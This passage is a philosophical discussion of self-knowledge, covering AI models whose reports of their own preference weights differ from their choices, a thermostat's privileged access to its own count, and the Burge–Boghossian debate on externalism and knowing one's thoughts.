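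Finding a difference that the profile leaves out requires looking inside the model, as Atkinson and colleagues did. One of their models that chose well but reported badly could be trained to recite the correct weights from a separate list. It might then choose and report exactly as an accurate model does. Whether it would know its own preferences, or only have a true description of them stored elsewhere, depends on whether self-knowledge requires the report to come from the preferences themselves. An input-output functionalist would say that it doesn't, though most functionalists would probably say that it does.

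An agent can also have a special way of knowing a state that its history completely fixes. Suppose the thermostat with a safety cut-out could announce its running count of cold readings. It would have a kind of privileged access to the count, because it would get the number straight from its memory, which nobody outside can see. Yet in thermostats of that design, the past readings completely fix the count. Similarly, a woman may know she is afraid of dogs without recalling any dog, even if her past encounters with dogs fully determine her fear.

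An agent may be unable to detect what fixes its thoughts. If Putnam and Davidson are right, Oscar's thoughts are about water rather than XYZ partly because of his surroundings, but he couldn't tell the two liquids apart. Tyler Burge argued in 1988 that Oscar can still know what he is thinking. His thought "I am thinking that water is wet" contains the thought it is about, so whatever fixes the content of one fixes the content of the other, and he can't be wrong. Paul Boghossian replied in 1989 with the example of a man who moves between the two planets without knowing it, and stays on each long enough for his word "water" to change its meaning. Each time he says what he is thinking, he is right. But if someone later told him about the moves and asked which liquid he had been thinking about last year, he would have to look up where he was living then.
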